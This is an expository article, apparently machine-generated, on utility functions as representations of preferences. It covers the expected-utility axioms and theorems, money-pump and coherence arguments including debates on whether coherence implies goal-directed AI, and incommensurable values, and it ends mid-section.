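# Utility functions as a representation of human preferences: what a numeric objective can and cannot capture

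## What a utility function is and when preferences have one

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that whichever of two outcomes an agent prefers gets the higher number. The concept is part of decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires affect choices, and economists, political scientists and philosophers all use it. When results are uncertain, an agent who uses a utility function weights the number for each possible result by its probability and picks the action with the highest average. Not every set of preferences has a utility function. Several theorems show which ones do, and the best known dates from the 1940s.

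The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Assigning 0 to Amsterdam, 1 to Bangkok and 2 to Cardiff turns her ranking into a utility function. Assigning 0, 1 and 500 works equally well, because only the order matters. Decision theorists call such a function ordinal. Each holiday is an outcome, which is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the traveller cares about, so "Bangkok" is shorthand for Bangkok with its weather, its cost and her company there.

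Some notation helps from here on. A ≼ B means that the chooser ranks B at least as high as A. If she also ranks A at least as high as B, she is indifferent (A ∼ B); if she does not, she strictly prefers B (A ≺ B). The full record of these rankings is her preference relation. For a finite list of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the relation satisfies two axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. For all A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
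- *Transitivity*: whoever ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, ranks C at least as high as A. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.

A utility function cannot represent preferences in which some options can't be compared, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It also cannot represent preferences that form a loop. A traveller who preferred Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff would need u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A), which no numbers satisfy. If she can compare every pair of options and her preferences contain no loops, she can order the options from worst to best and give higher numbers to those she prefers.

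How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify what a person prefers with what she chooses, and since she has to choose something, her preferences are automatically complete. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, and a person may lack such a judgement. For example, some people probably cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

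Whether preferences count as transitive depends on how the outcomes are described, as Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*. Someone who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c seems to violate transitivity. But if she splits a into "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c", her preferences put the four resulting outcomes in a consistent order. If she may always do this, no pattern of choice violates transitivity. The philosopher John Broome would allow the split only where it is not irrational to prefer one version to the other. This solves the problem, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and many people value the theory for avoiding such judgements.

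### From a ranking to a scale

A ranking of outcomes is enough when outcomes are certain, but not when they depend on chance. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If the utilities are only ordinal, this average can't reliably rank lotteries, because different numbers can preserve the order of the outcomes but change which lottery has the higher average. For example, an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

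Averaging utilities makes sense only if the differences between the numbers are meaningful. Decision theorists call such numbers cardinal utilities. They can be obtained by asking a person to choose between lotteries, a method the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern later based their theory on the same method.

Set Amsterdam, the worst holiday, at 0 and Cardiff, the best, at 1. Then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with probability p and to Amsterdam otherwise. With p close to 1 she takes the lottery. With p close to 0 she takes Bangkok. Somewhere in between she does not mind which she gets, and that p is the utility of Bangkok. Suppose it is 0.7. Then

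u(Bangkok) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

If the lowest p she would accept were 0.05, that would suggest she thinks Bangkok is hardly better than Amsterdam, while 0.98 would suggest she thinks it is nearly as good as Cardiff.

Her single answer about Bangkok lets us calculate the expected utility of lotteries she has never considered. An even gamble between Cardiff and Bangkok has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. A lottery with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. If she ranks lotteries by expected utility, she prefers the even gamble, and an experimenter can check whether she does.

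### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

That "if" is a large one. Nothing so far gives the traveller a reason to value a lottery at the average of its prizes and not, say, at its worst prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with conditions on preferences alone. Write {pA, (1 − p)C} for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Completeness and transitivity now apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes, and two axioms join them:

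- *Continuity*: no outcome is so good or so bad that nothing can outweigh a small enough probability of it. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that {pC, (1 − p)A} ∼ B.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1 − p)C} ≼ {pB, (1 − p)C}.

The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them, on the understanding that the chooser treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. Her preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for any lotteries L and M,

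L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes of L and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities.

The easy direction is that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Her ranking follows the order of numbers, so it is complete and transitive. Mixing C into both A and B adds the same term, (1 − p)u(C), to both sides of the comparison, so the term cancels.

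The proof in the other direction constructs the utility function, mostly as in the holiday example. Because the chooser's preferences are complete and transitive, she can order the outcomes from worst to best. The worst gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. For each outcome in between, continuity guarantees a gamble on the best and worst that she finds exactly as good, and the gamble's chance of the best becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change how good the lottery is to her. The result is a lottery of lotteries whose only final prizes are the best and worst outcomes, so it reduces to a single gamble between them. Its chance of the best outcome is p₁u(O₁) + … + pₙu(Oₙ), which is the original lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that she prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so she ranks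 all lotteries by their expected utility.

In the even gamble between Cardiff and Bangkok, we can replace Bangkok with its equivalent, a 70% chance of Cardiff. The traveller then reaches Cardiff with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. So 0.85 is the chance of Cardiff that she would accept in exchange for the gamble, not a quantity of pleasure.

All four axioms have critics. Some people doubt completeness because a person may have a preferential gap, meaning they have no preference between two options and still have none after one is slightly improved. Lexical priority, where one concern always decides and others only break ties, violates continuity. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can be led through a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the trader worse off.

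Continuity seems false to many people when a life is at stake. They say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply: the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing a street carries a tiny chance of death. This shows that people do accept such trades, but not quite that they ought to, or that the same holds for every outcome.

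Independence is the most important of the axioms, but von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it explicitly, not even in the third edition of their book in 1953. Fishburn and Wakker reconstructed its history in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, using papers, letters and conversations with the surviving participants. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first statements of the axiom, in the same journal issue in 1950. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's mathematics was still correct, because they had applied the mixing operation to whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single ones. That makes sense only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one never changes how good the mixture is, which is independence in another form.

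They compared the step to adding masses in physics, where swapping one object on a scale for another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker accept the mathematical parallel but reject it as evidence for the claim about lotteries. The claim about masses is beyond dispute, whereas research on how people handle risk has found many cases where the claim about lotteries fails.

Independence has a better argument as a standard for what people should do. A right shoe makes a left shoe more valuable because its owner can have both, but someone holding a lottery over A and C gets only one of them, so C can't make A better or worse. The economist Paul Samuelson hesitated over the axiom until 1950, when he accepted it after what he called "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

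### What the numbers leave open

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. Put them at 1 and 5 instead, and everything else moves along:

| Option | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| 35% chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Bangkok | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Even gamble between Cardiff and Bangkok | 0.85 | 4.4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |

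Each number in the right-hand column is four times the one in the left-hand column, plus 1. In general, if u represents a person's preferences over lotteries as expected utility, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Her preferences therefore determine the numbers except for the choice of unit and starting point.

"Twice as good" therefore has no meaning on this scale. In the left column, Bangkok scores exactly twice as much as the 35% chance of Cardiff. In the right column it scores about 1.6 times as much, although both columns describe the same traveller. The same happens with temperature. 20 degrees Celsius is double 10 degrees Celsius, but in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees. Ratios between differences stay the same when the scale changes. In both columns, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is 70% of the difference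 between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

These ratios reflect a person's attitude to risk. Someone whose whole savings are $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. Her refusal is consistent with the axioms and shows only that u($1,000) is greater than 0.2 × u($10,000) + 0.8 × u($0). If u($0) is set to 0 and u($10,000) to 1, then u($1,000) is more than 0.2, even though $1,000 is only a tenth of $10,000. Her utility rises steeply at first and then flattens. Economists use this curvature to measure how much a person dislikes monetary risk.

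Comparing two people is harder still. If a second traveller has exactly the same preferences as the first, down to the 0.7 for Bangkok, and one of them can go to Cardiff while the other goes to Bangkok, their utility functions don't tell us which arrangement would produce more total satisfaction. The holidays may range from torment to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to slightly less bad for the other, even though both would make the same choices between lotteries. Multiplying one traveller's numbers by a thousand doesn't change her preferences, but it makes her outweigh the other in any sum. Adding or comparing their utilities requires a further assumption, for example that everybody's worst outcome counts as 0 and everybody's best as 1. That rule may be fair for some purposes, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

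### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a lottery as known. Most decisions come without known probabilities, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In his theory, a person chooses between acts, each of which has an outcome for every state the world might be in. For example, a stroll without an umbrella is very comfortable if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains. If a person can win the same prize by betting on either of two events, her choice shows which she thinks is likelier. Her probability of rain is 0.3 if she is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if one of thirty winning tickets is drawn from a hundred that she regards as equally likely. Such bets reveal her beliefs only if the size of the prize does not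 change which event she bets on, and if an outcome is worth the same to her in every state. Savage made both conditions axioms. His sure-thing principle takes the place of the independence axiom. He illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and so should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, she ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its unit and zero point.

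The theory requires the person to have preferences over a very large set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that yields it in every state. As Thoma remarks, one of these is an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory doesn't need these strange acts, but preferences alone then no longer determine a single probability function.

### Three claims that share a word

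The meaning of "utility" has changed more than once. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli used it to explain why nobody would pay much for a coin game with an infinite average payout. He proposed that people average the utility of the money, which grows more slowly than the money itself. Later in the century, Jeremy Bentham understood utility as pleasure and the absence of pain. The ordinalist economists who followed Vilfredo Pareto in the early 1900s stopped treating utility as a quantity and used it only to rank options. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern made it a quantity again, based on preferences between gambles, and they included a proof in the 1947 edition of their book.

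As a result, "she has a utility function" can mean that her choices look as if she were maximising a function, that her mind contains the function and uses it to choose, or that the number the function assigns to an outcome measures how good that outcome is. People easily confuse these claims. The theorem establishes only the first, and only for people who satisfy the axioms.

Suppose a traveller chooses between lotteries by following a card on which a friend has written which of any two to take. If the friend's entries obey the axioms, some utility function reproduces every choice she makes. The function represents her choices but does not cause them, since she has never computed an average and may want nothing except to follow the card. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were modest on this point. They asked whether they had proved too much, and replied that they had practically defined utility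 as the thing one may average.

Thoma calls theorists who stop there and treat utility as a convenient summary of preferences constructivists. On their view, "maximise your expected utility" is not advice a person can follow. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she already maximises it by acting on them, and if they do not, she has no utility function to maximise. The only advice she can follow is to have preferences that satisfy the axioms.

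Realists hold that utility is a psychological quantity, usually the strength of a desire. They can tell someone to maximise it whether or not her preferences are in order, and can fault her if she fails. But they need more than the theorem to identify this quantity, because other functions fit the same choices. Let v = 10ᵘ, so that Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok about 5 and Cardiff 10. Suppose the traveller values a lottery by raising the v of each prize to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. An even gamble between Cardiff and Bangkok then scores about 7.1, which is 10 to the power of its average u, 0.85. Someone who ranks lotteries this way makes the same choices as someone who ranks them by average u. Yet the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is larger than the step from Bangkok to Cardiff in u, and smaller in v. We therefore can't tell from her choices which set of numbers,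 if either, measures the strength of her desires.

A realist can give an independent reason for averaging. One such argument, which Thoma takes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, starts from the premise that utility covers everything a person cares about. If so, a person facing uncertainty should choose by their best estimate of the utility they will get. Any weighted sum that differs from the expectation is a worse estimate, because some expectation lies closer to the truth whatever happens. The argument works only if there is a quantity to estimate, which constructivists deny.

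Philosophers mostly regard utilities as psychologically real, while economists mostly regard them as representations of preference. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that the psychological reading is better for describing how people behave, and that the economists' reading is indispensable for saying how they should behave. If that is right, psychological evidence matters much more when utility functions are used to describe behaviour than when they are used to prescribe it.

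The claim about goodness goes furthest beyond the theorem. Suppose the traveller picks Amsterdam because a friend is ill there. If the outcomes include the friend's illness, Amsterdam has the highest utility for her, even though she may have a miserable week. *Lessons from economics* identifies a common source of error in economists' two uses of "utility". They use it for a person's wellbeing when they add across people to measure social welfare, and for the value of a function that represents a person's preferences when they study choice.

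Treating a utility function as a measure of wellbeing requires an extra premise. In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, Broome (1992) calls it Bernoulli's hypothesis, that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expectation of good. The premise matters greatly in ethics because the economist John Harsanyi derived from expected utility theory that overall good is a sum of individual utilities. He offered this as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that the best state of affairs has the greatest total wellbeing. The economist Amartya Sen objected, as Weymark (2005) reconstructs it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, meaning that it represents only how prospects are ranked, while utilitarianism needs actual amounts of wellbeing. For example, the functions u and v both fit the traveller's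 choices, but they differ on which holiday is the bigger improvement over the one ranked below it. We need a further assumption to determine which of them, if either, tracks her wellbeing.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies on Harsanyi's behalf that the objection assumes "wellbeing" has a more precise meaning than it does. If the word does not already refer to one exact quantity, there is no separate fact about wellbeing for utility to represent correctly or incorrectly, and Harsanyi has defended utilitarianism as far as anyone could coherently ask. If Greaves is right, a theorist may use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as the measure of wellbeing without making a mistake, but she is then giving a vague word an exact meaning that people's choices between gambles do not determine.

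## The view that consistent preferences amount to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy their axioms, but the proof doesn't show why anyone should satisfy them. Some decision theorists and AI researchers think people should, because anyone who violates the axioms can end up worse off by their own standards and get nothing in return. On this view, anyone who reliably avoids such losses chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, whatever they happen to want.

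Savage compared his axioms to logic. A person whose preferences violate them has something to correct, much as she would if two of her beliefs contradicted each other. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls Savage's method of starting from preferences orthodox. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a concrete example of the harm inconsistency does. If you prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, you will waste a lot of time taking taxis from one city to the next.

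Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes the broadest version of the case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argues that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility must be using a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. He says that a large family of theorems supports this conclusion from different directions, and that no rival to expected utility has similar support.

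### The money pump

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms one at a time in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He begins with a story from 1955 about a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the higher title is worth more to him than $500. For the same reason, he prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But $1,000 is a lot of money, so he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, which makes his preferences a loop.

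The dean notices these preferences and charges the candidate $20 to replace the full professorship with the assistant one, another $20 to replace that with the associate one, and a third $20 to return the full professorship. The candidate now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

This simple pump can fail if the candidate looks ahead. Suppose he knows that the dean will make these three offers and stop at the first refusal. He sees that if he accepts the second offer he will also accept the third, and will end up where he began with $60 less. So he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. He has paid $20 for a job he prefers to the one he started with, and that is not a mistake.

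Gustafsson's solution is to ask for the money first. The dean offers to end the discussion for $20 and let the candidate keep the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship in exchange for the full one, at no charge. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer the assistant professorship, also at no charge. Accepting any offer ends the series. The candidate reasons backwards:

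1. At the last offer he would take the assistant professorship, because he prefers it to the full one.
2. At the middle offer, refusing therefore means becoming an assistant professor. He prefers to be an associate professor, so he would accept.
3. At the first offer, refusing therefore means becoming an associate professor. He prefers the full professorship even with $20 less, so he pays.

He could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers, but in this case his foresight leads him to pay. Gustafsson also describes a longer series in which someone with looped preferences pays more than $1,000,000, provided that adding a penny to every option doesn't break the loop.

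The argument assumes that the candidate would give up at least a little of something he values, not necessarily money, to get what he prefers. It also assumes that he chooses by comparing only the options still open to him, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Without the second assumption, a candidate could avoid any loss by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. Gustafsson replies that at the last offer this candidate would be turning down a job he prefers, all things considered. If he has instead changed his preferences so that he now wants to refuse, he no longer has a loop, which is the change the argument was meant to bring about.

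Few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they encounter. That is a reasonable answer if the question is what rationality requires. But it means we can learn little from the pump about how much people lose in practice by having looped preferences, or whether anything will remove those preferences.

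### The argument for independence

Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Many people have these preferences, which together violate independence. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss comes before it and heads pays nothing. Someone who maximises expected utility would choose the same way both times, depending on whether the extra $4 million would improve her life at least one-ninth as much as the first million.

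Yudkowsky uses a switch to turn the pattern into a money pump. At A, the switch gives the woman $1 million if a coin lands tails. At B, tails gives her a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and she pays a penny to move it to B, because before the toss she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The coin lands tails. She now prefers the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She gets the same million she would have received had she left the switch at A, but has spent two cents.

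A woman with foresight would see that she was going to move the switch back, and would keep her first penny. *Money-Pump Arguments* has a version that works against her too. She starts with a 45% chance of $5 million, made up of a coin toss and then, on tails, the 90% gamble. Before the toss, a dealer says that if the coin lands tails he will offer her $1 million in place of the gamble, unless she pays him $100 now not to. She knows she would accept the offer, so not paying would give her a 50% chance of $1 million. She prefers the 45% chance of $5 million even after paying $100, so she pays. She could have had the same chance for free by refusing to pay and then turning down the $1 million.

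For this to work, she must know every offer in advance and correctly predict what she will choose later. She must also judge the later choice only by what can still happen, so after tails she ignores that the coin might have landed heads. Not everyone accepts that last condition. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, argues that people can give up independence without becoming exploitable. One way is to judge whole plans in advance and keep to them. The woman decides before the toss to take the 90% gamble, and takes it when the time comes. Gustafsson objects that once the coin has landed, her reason for the plan is gone, and she would be choosing what she likes less.

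Independence and separability are closely related. Both require her to ignore what the other result of the coin toss would give her, independence before the toss and separability after it. Somebody who doubts independence therefore also has grounds to doubt separability, and the money pump is unlikely to persuade them. But it does show that if the woman rejects independence, she must either pay the dealer or sometimes carry out a plan that she would not choose afresh.

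The rest of the case is less secure. The theorem needs a strong form of independence. Gustafsson's argument for that form relies on completeness, and the money-pump argument for completeness depends on an assumption that Thornley (2023) rejects in *There are no coherence theorems*. For continuity, Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money pump. Someone who won't accept any chance of death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however tiny, so an exploiter can collect the money while giving up almost nothing. Gustafsson admits that this may be less obviously irrational.

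### The complete class theorem

A money pump shows that a particular inconsistency can lose a person money. Yudkowsky uses the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem to argue for a more general result, that anyone who avoids dominated strategies must weight outcomes by probabilities.

The theorem is about choosing a rule for what to do after each possible observation, when nobody knows which of several states of the world is the true one. Each rule has an expected loss in each state. A rule is dominated if another rule has no higher loss in any state and a lower loss in at least one. In the simplest version there are finitely many states, the chooser may pick between rules at random, and the set of achievable losses is bounded and includes its boundary. Then for every undominated rule there are weights w₁ to wₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that the rule minimises

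w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ,

where R₁ to Rₙ are its expected losses in the n states. The weights work exactly like prior probabilities, meaning probabilities assigned to the states before any observation. Whoever follows the rule acts like someone who holds those probabilities, updates them on the evidence and minimises expected loss.

Take a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has an infection or an allergy and has no test to run. The losses are weeks of illness:

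| Treatment | If it is an infection | If it is an allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 1 | 9 |
| Antihistamine | 6 | 2 |
| Half a dose of each | 5 | 7 |

Tossing a coin between the full treatments is better than giving the half doses, even though the half doses look like a sensible compromise because neither full treatment is better in both cases. The coin toss gives an average loss of 3.5 weeks for an infection and 5.5 weeks for an allergy, both lower than with the half doses. The half doses are also not the best choice at any probability of infection. The antibiotic has the lowest expected loss if that probability is above 7/12, and the antihistamine has the lowest if it is below.

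The theorem assumes that the losses are already given. It also assumes that the doctor should judge a coin toss by its average loss, which is much of what critics of expected utility dispute. If nine weeks of illness are far more than nine times as bad as one, the doctor needs a better scale than weeks before the theorem applies. So the theorem gives someone who already has a utility scale a strong reason to act as if they had probabilities, but it doesn't show that everyone has such a scale. It also doesn't require the weights to stay the same from one decision problem to the next.

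### Caring about more than one thing

Yudkowsky argues that caring about many things makes consistent exchange rates more important, in reply to the common objection that a single number can't represent someone who cares about many things. He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as possible with $100 million. If Robert spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down ten dialysis machines that together cost $1 million and would save three lives each, he could save 29 more people by moving the money. To rule out every such improvement, he must act as if a life had a consistent price, even if he doesn't care about money and never thinks of a figure. Complications arise when an option is too large for the remaining budget.

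The same reasoning applies without a common goal such as saving lives. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, which is three apples fewer than she started with and no more oranges, so we can see that she lost out without knowing how much she likes oranges.

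A utility function can also cover concerns that are not goods, such as fairness, if the outcomes include them. For example, a parent has one ticket to a show and two children, Ann and Ben. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If the only outcomes are "Ann goes" and "Ben goes", each with utility 1, the coin toss also has expected utility 1, and her preference for it violates independence. If the outcomes also include "Ann goes after a fair toss" and "Ben goes after a fair toss", each of these can have utility 1.2, and her preference no longer violates independence.

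Promises, regret and variety can be handled in the same way. Keeping $50 by breaking a promise is a different outcome from just keeping $50, as is winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million from just winning nothing. Someone who wants curry only if they had pasta yesterday has preferences about the week's menu rather than about each dinner separately. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to fly her to Paris and then pays it to fly her home. She is back where she started with less money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

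Yudkowsky accepts that people may value the feeling of being certain, but says that this does not fit the theory. The theorem requires preferences over every lottery that one can build from the outcomes. If one outcome is "$1 million and the relief of having been certain of it", a lottery with a 50% chance of that outcome is impossible, so it is unclear what a preference about it would be.

### When any behaviour fits

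If outcomes may contain so much, the candidate who paid the dean has a defence too. Perhaps he enjoys swapping contracts. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), showed that a defence of this kind is always available. Take any agent, and write down what it would do after every possible history of the world. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

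A utility function can assign 1, its highest possible score, to whatever the agent does at each step. A machine that only twitches maximises such a function, and so does a person who pays the dean $20 whenever the dean asks. We therefore can't predict what something will do next just from knowing that it maximises a utility function. Shah concluded that we can't infer that a very intelligent AI system pursues goals merely from being able to describe it as an expected-utility maximiser. The reply *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees that his argument is technically sound but says he misses a connection between consistency and goals.

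The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still true, and it still restricts a person's preferences between lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. But under Shah's construction, observing a person's choices can never reveal a violation. No two choices happen at the same point in history, so if an outcome includes the whole history, no choice can conflict with another.

Supporters can reply that they never meant outcomes to include everything. In each of his examples, Yudkowsky states in advance whether the agent cares about lives, fruit or money. With the outcomes fixed, the claim can be tested. If the parent's outcomes record who gets the ticket and whether the toss was fair, then once Ann has won the toss, the parent should not want to toss again. If she keeps asking for another toss, this description of her preferences is wrong.

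But someone must then decide which differences between outcomes count. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only choices. Gustafsson allows this person to distinguish two ways of staying at home, because staying at home may be cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering but not if it is Rome. He does not allow the dean's candidate to distinguish "a professorship and $20 less" from "a professorship and $20 less when I could have kept the $20". He says the lost $20 is a sunk cost by the time the candidate compares them, and it is irrational to care about it.

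Like Broome's rule, this requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Using a short list of features chosen for convenience avoids that judgement, but it may leave out the fairness or the promise that explains the choice. The axioms can't settle disagreements about whether something like a fair toss should matter, so the view works best where people already agree on what matters, as they mostly do about Robert's budget.

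### Utility without complete worlds

The AI researcher Abram Demski keeps expected utility but changes what the numbers are assigned to. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he criticises the idea that a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a number to each complete physical description of the universe. Such a function would have to identify beauty or consciousness from a description of particles before it could assign value to either. People don't reason from complete descriptions of the universe, and they may not have access to any.

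Demski instead uses Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped to develop. In it, both probability and utility belong to events. An event is anything the agent can consider, such as "I go to Bangkok", and it may leave almost everything else open. The main condition is that an event's utility must be the average of the utilities of the ways it could happen. If X and Y can't both happen, and at least one has a probability above zero, then

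U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose the traveller gives a dry trip to Bangkok probability 0.3 and utility 0.8, and a wet one probability 0.1 and utility 0.4. Then going to Bangkok has utility (0.24 + 0.04) / 0.4 = 0.7. She could divide the wet trip further, into one with a friend and one without, but she never needs a complete description of the world.

Demski's main example is a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. A program that calculates this utility from a complete history must search for the day the agent presses the button. If that day never comes, the program runs forever, so the function is not computable. An agent that works with events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will on the first day, 1/8 on the second and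 so on. The expected utility is then 0. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, the probability is 1/5 and the expected utility is −6. Pressing the button gives 10 at once, so the agent presses it.

This doesn't always work. A review under Demski's post describes a case in which the button is pressed only if a randomly chosen computer program eventually stops. It is possible to calculate the probability that the button is pressed by any given day, but no program can calculate the probability that it is ever pressed. Demski later explained that he had combined separate points, and that events can have beliefs and utilities assigned to them whether or not the underlying function is computable.

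He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions". This is more realistic because a person can judge a trip to Bangkok without judging a whole universe. But they must still be able to rank any two events they consider, even when one is two more people learning to read and the other is two more people living to sixty.

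## The view that some values cannot be put on one scale

Many philosophers deny that people can rank everything they consider. Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality and other ultimate values conflict and have no common measure. This idea can lead to two objections to utility functions. One is that people have no ranking of some pairs of options, which contradicts completeness. The other is that people let one concern settle a choice before a lesser concern counts, which contradicts continuity. One can accept either objection and reject the other. For example, a person who always puts safety first may still be able to rank any two options.

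### Two careers and a small raise

Suppose a woman can become a lawyer or a clarinettist. She expects to succeed at either, and after long thought she prefers neither. The law firm then raises its offer from $100,000 a year to $101,000. She would rather have the law career with the raise than without it, so if she had been indifferent between law and music, she would now choose law. But she still prefers neither, so she was not indifferent.

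The two careers are an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general argument. Write L for the law career, L⁺ for the law career with the raise, and M for music. She makes three judgements:

1. She prefers neither L nor M.
2. She prefers L⁺ to L.
3. She does not prefer L⁺ to M.

If she were indifferent between L and M, then, since she ranks L⁺ above L, she would by transitivity rank L⁺ above M, which contradicts the third judgement. For a utility function, indifference requires u(L) = u(M), so u(L⁺) > u(L) implies u(L⁺) > u(M). So no utility function fits all three judgements, and she has a preferential gap. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

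The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. R. Duncan Luce published the version about preferences in 1958, before Raz's example, and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The gap has limits, since a million-dollar salary might well settle the matter. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) points out that options are incommensurable, not the values behind them, so the gap doesn't arise just because law and music are different kinds of thing. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, while another may have a gap between the same baskets. People could therefore have utility functions even if Berlin is right that there are many ultimate values. The third judgement, that the raise doesn't settle the choice, is what rules one out.

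### Four explanations of the gap

The simplest explanation is that the woman has a preference but doesn't know what it is. Suppose she prefers music by the equivalent of $3,000 a year, but can judge such differences only to within $10,000. She will hesitate over the original offers and still hesitate after a raise of $1,000. Philosophers who explain hard choices this way are called epistemicists.

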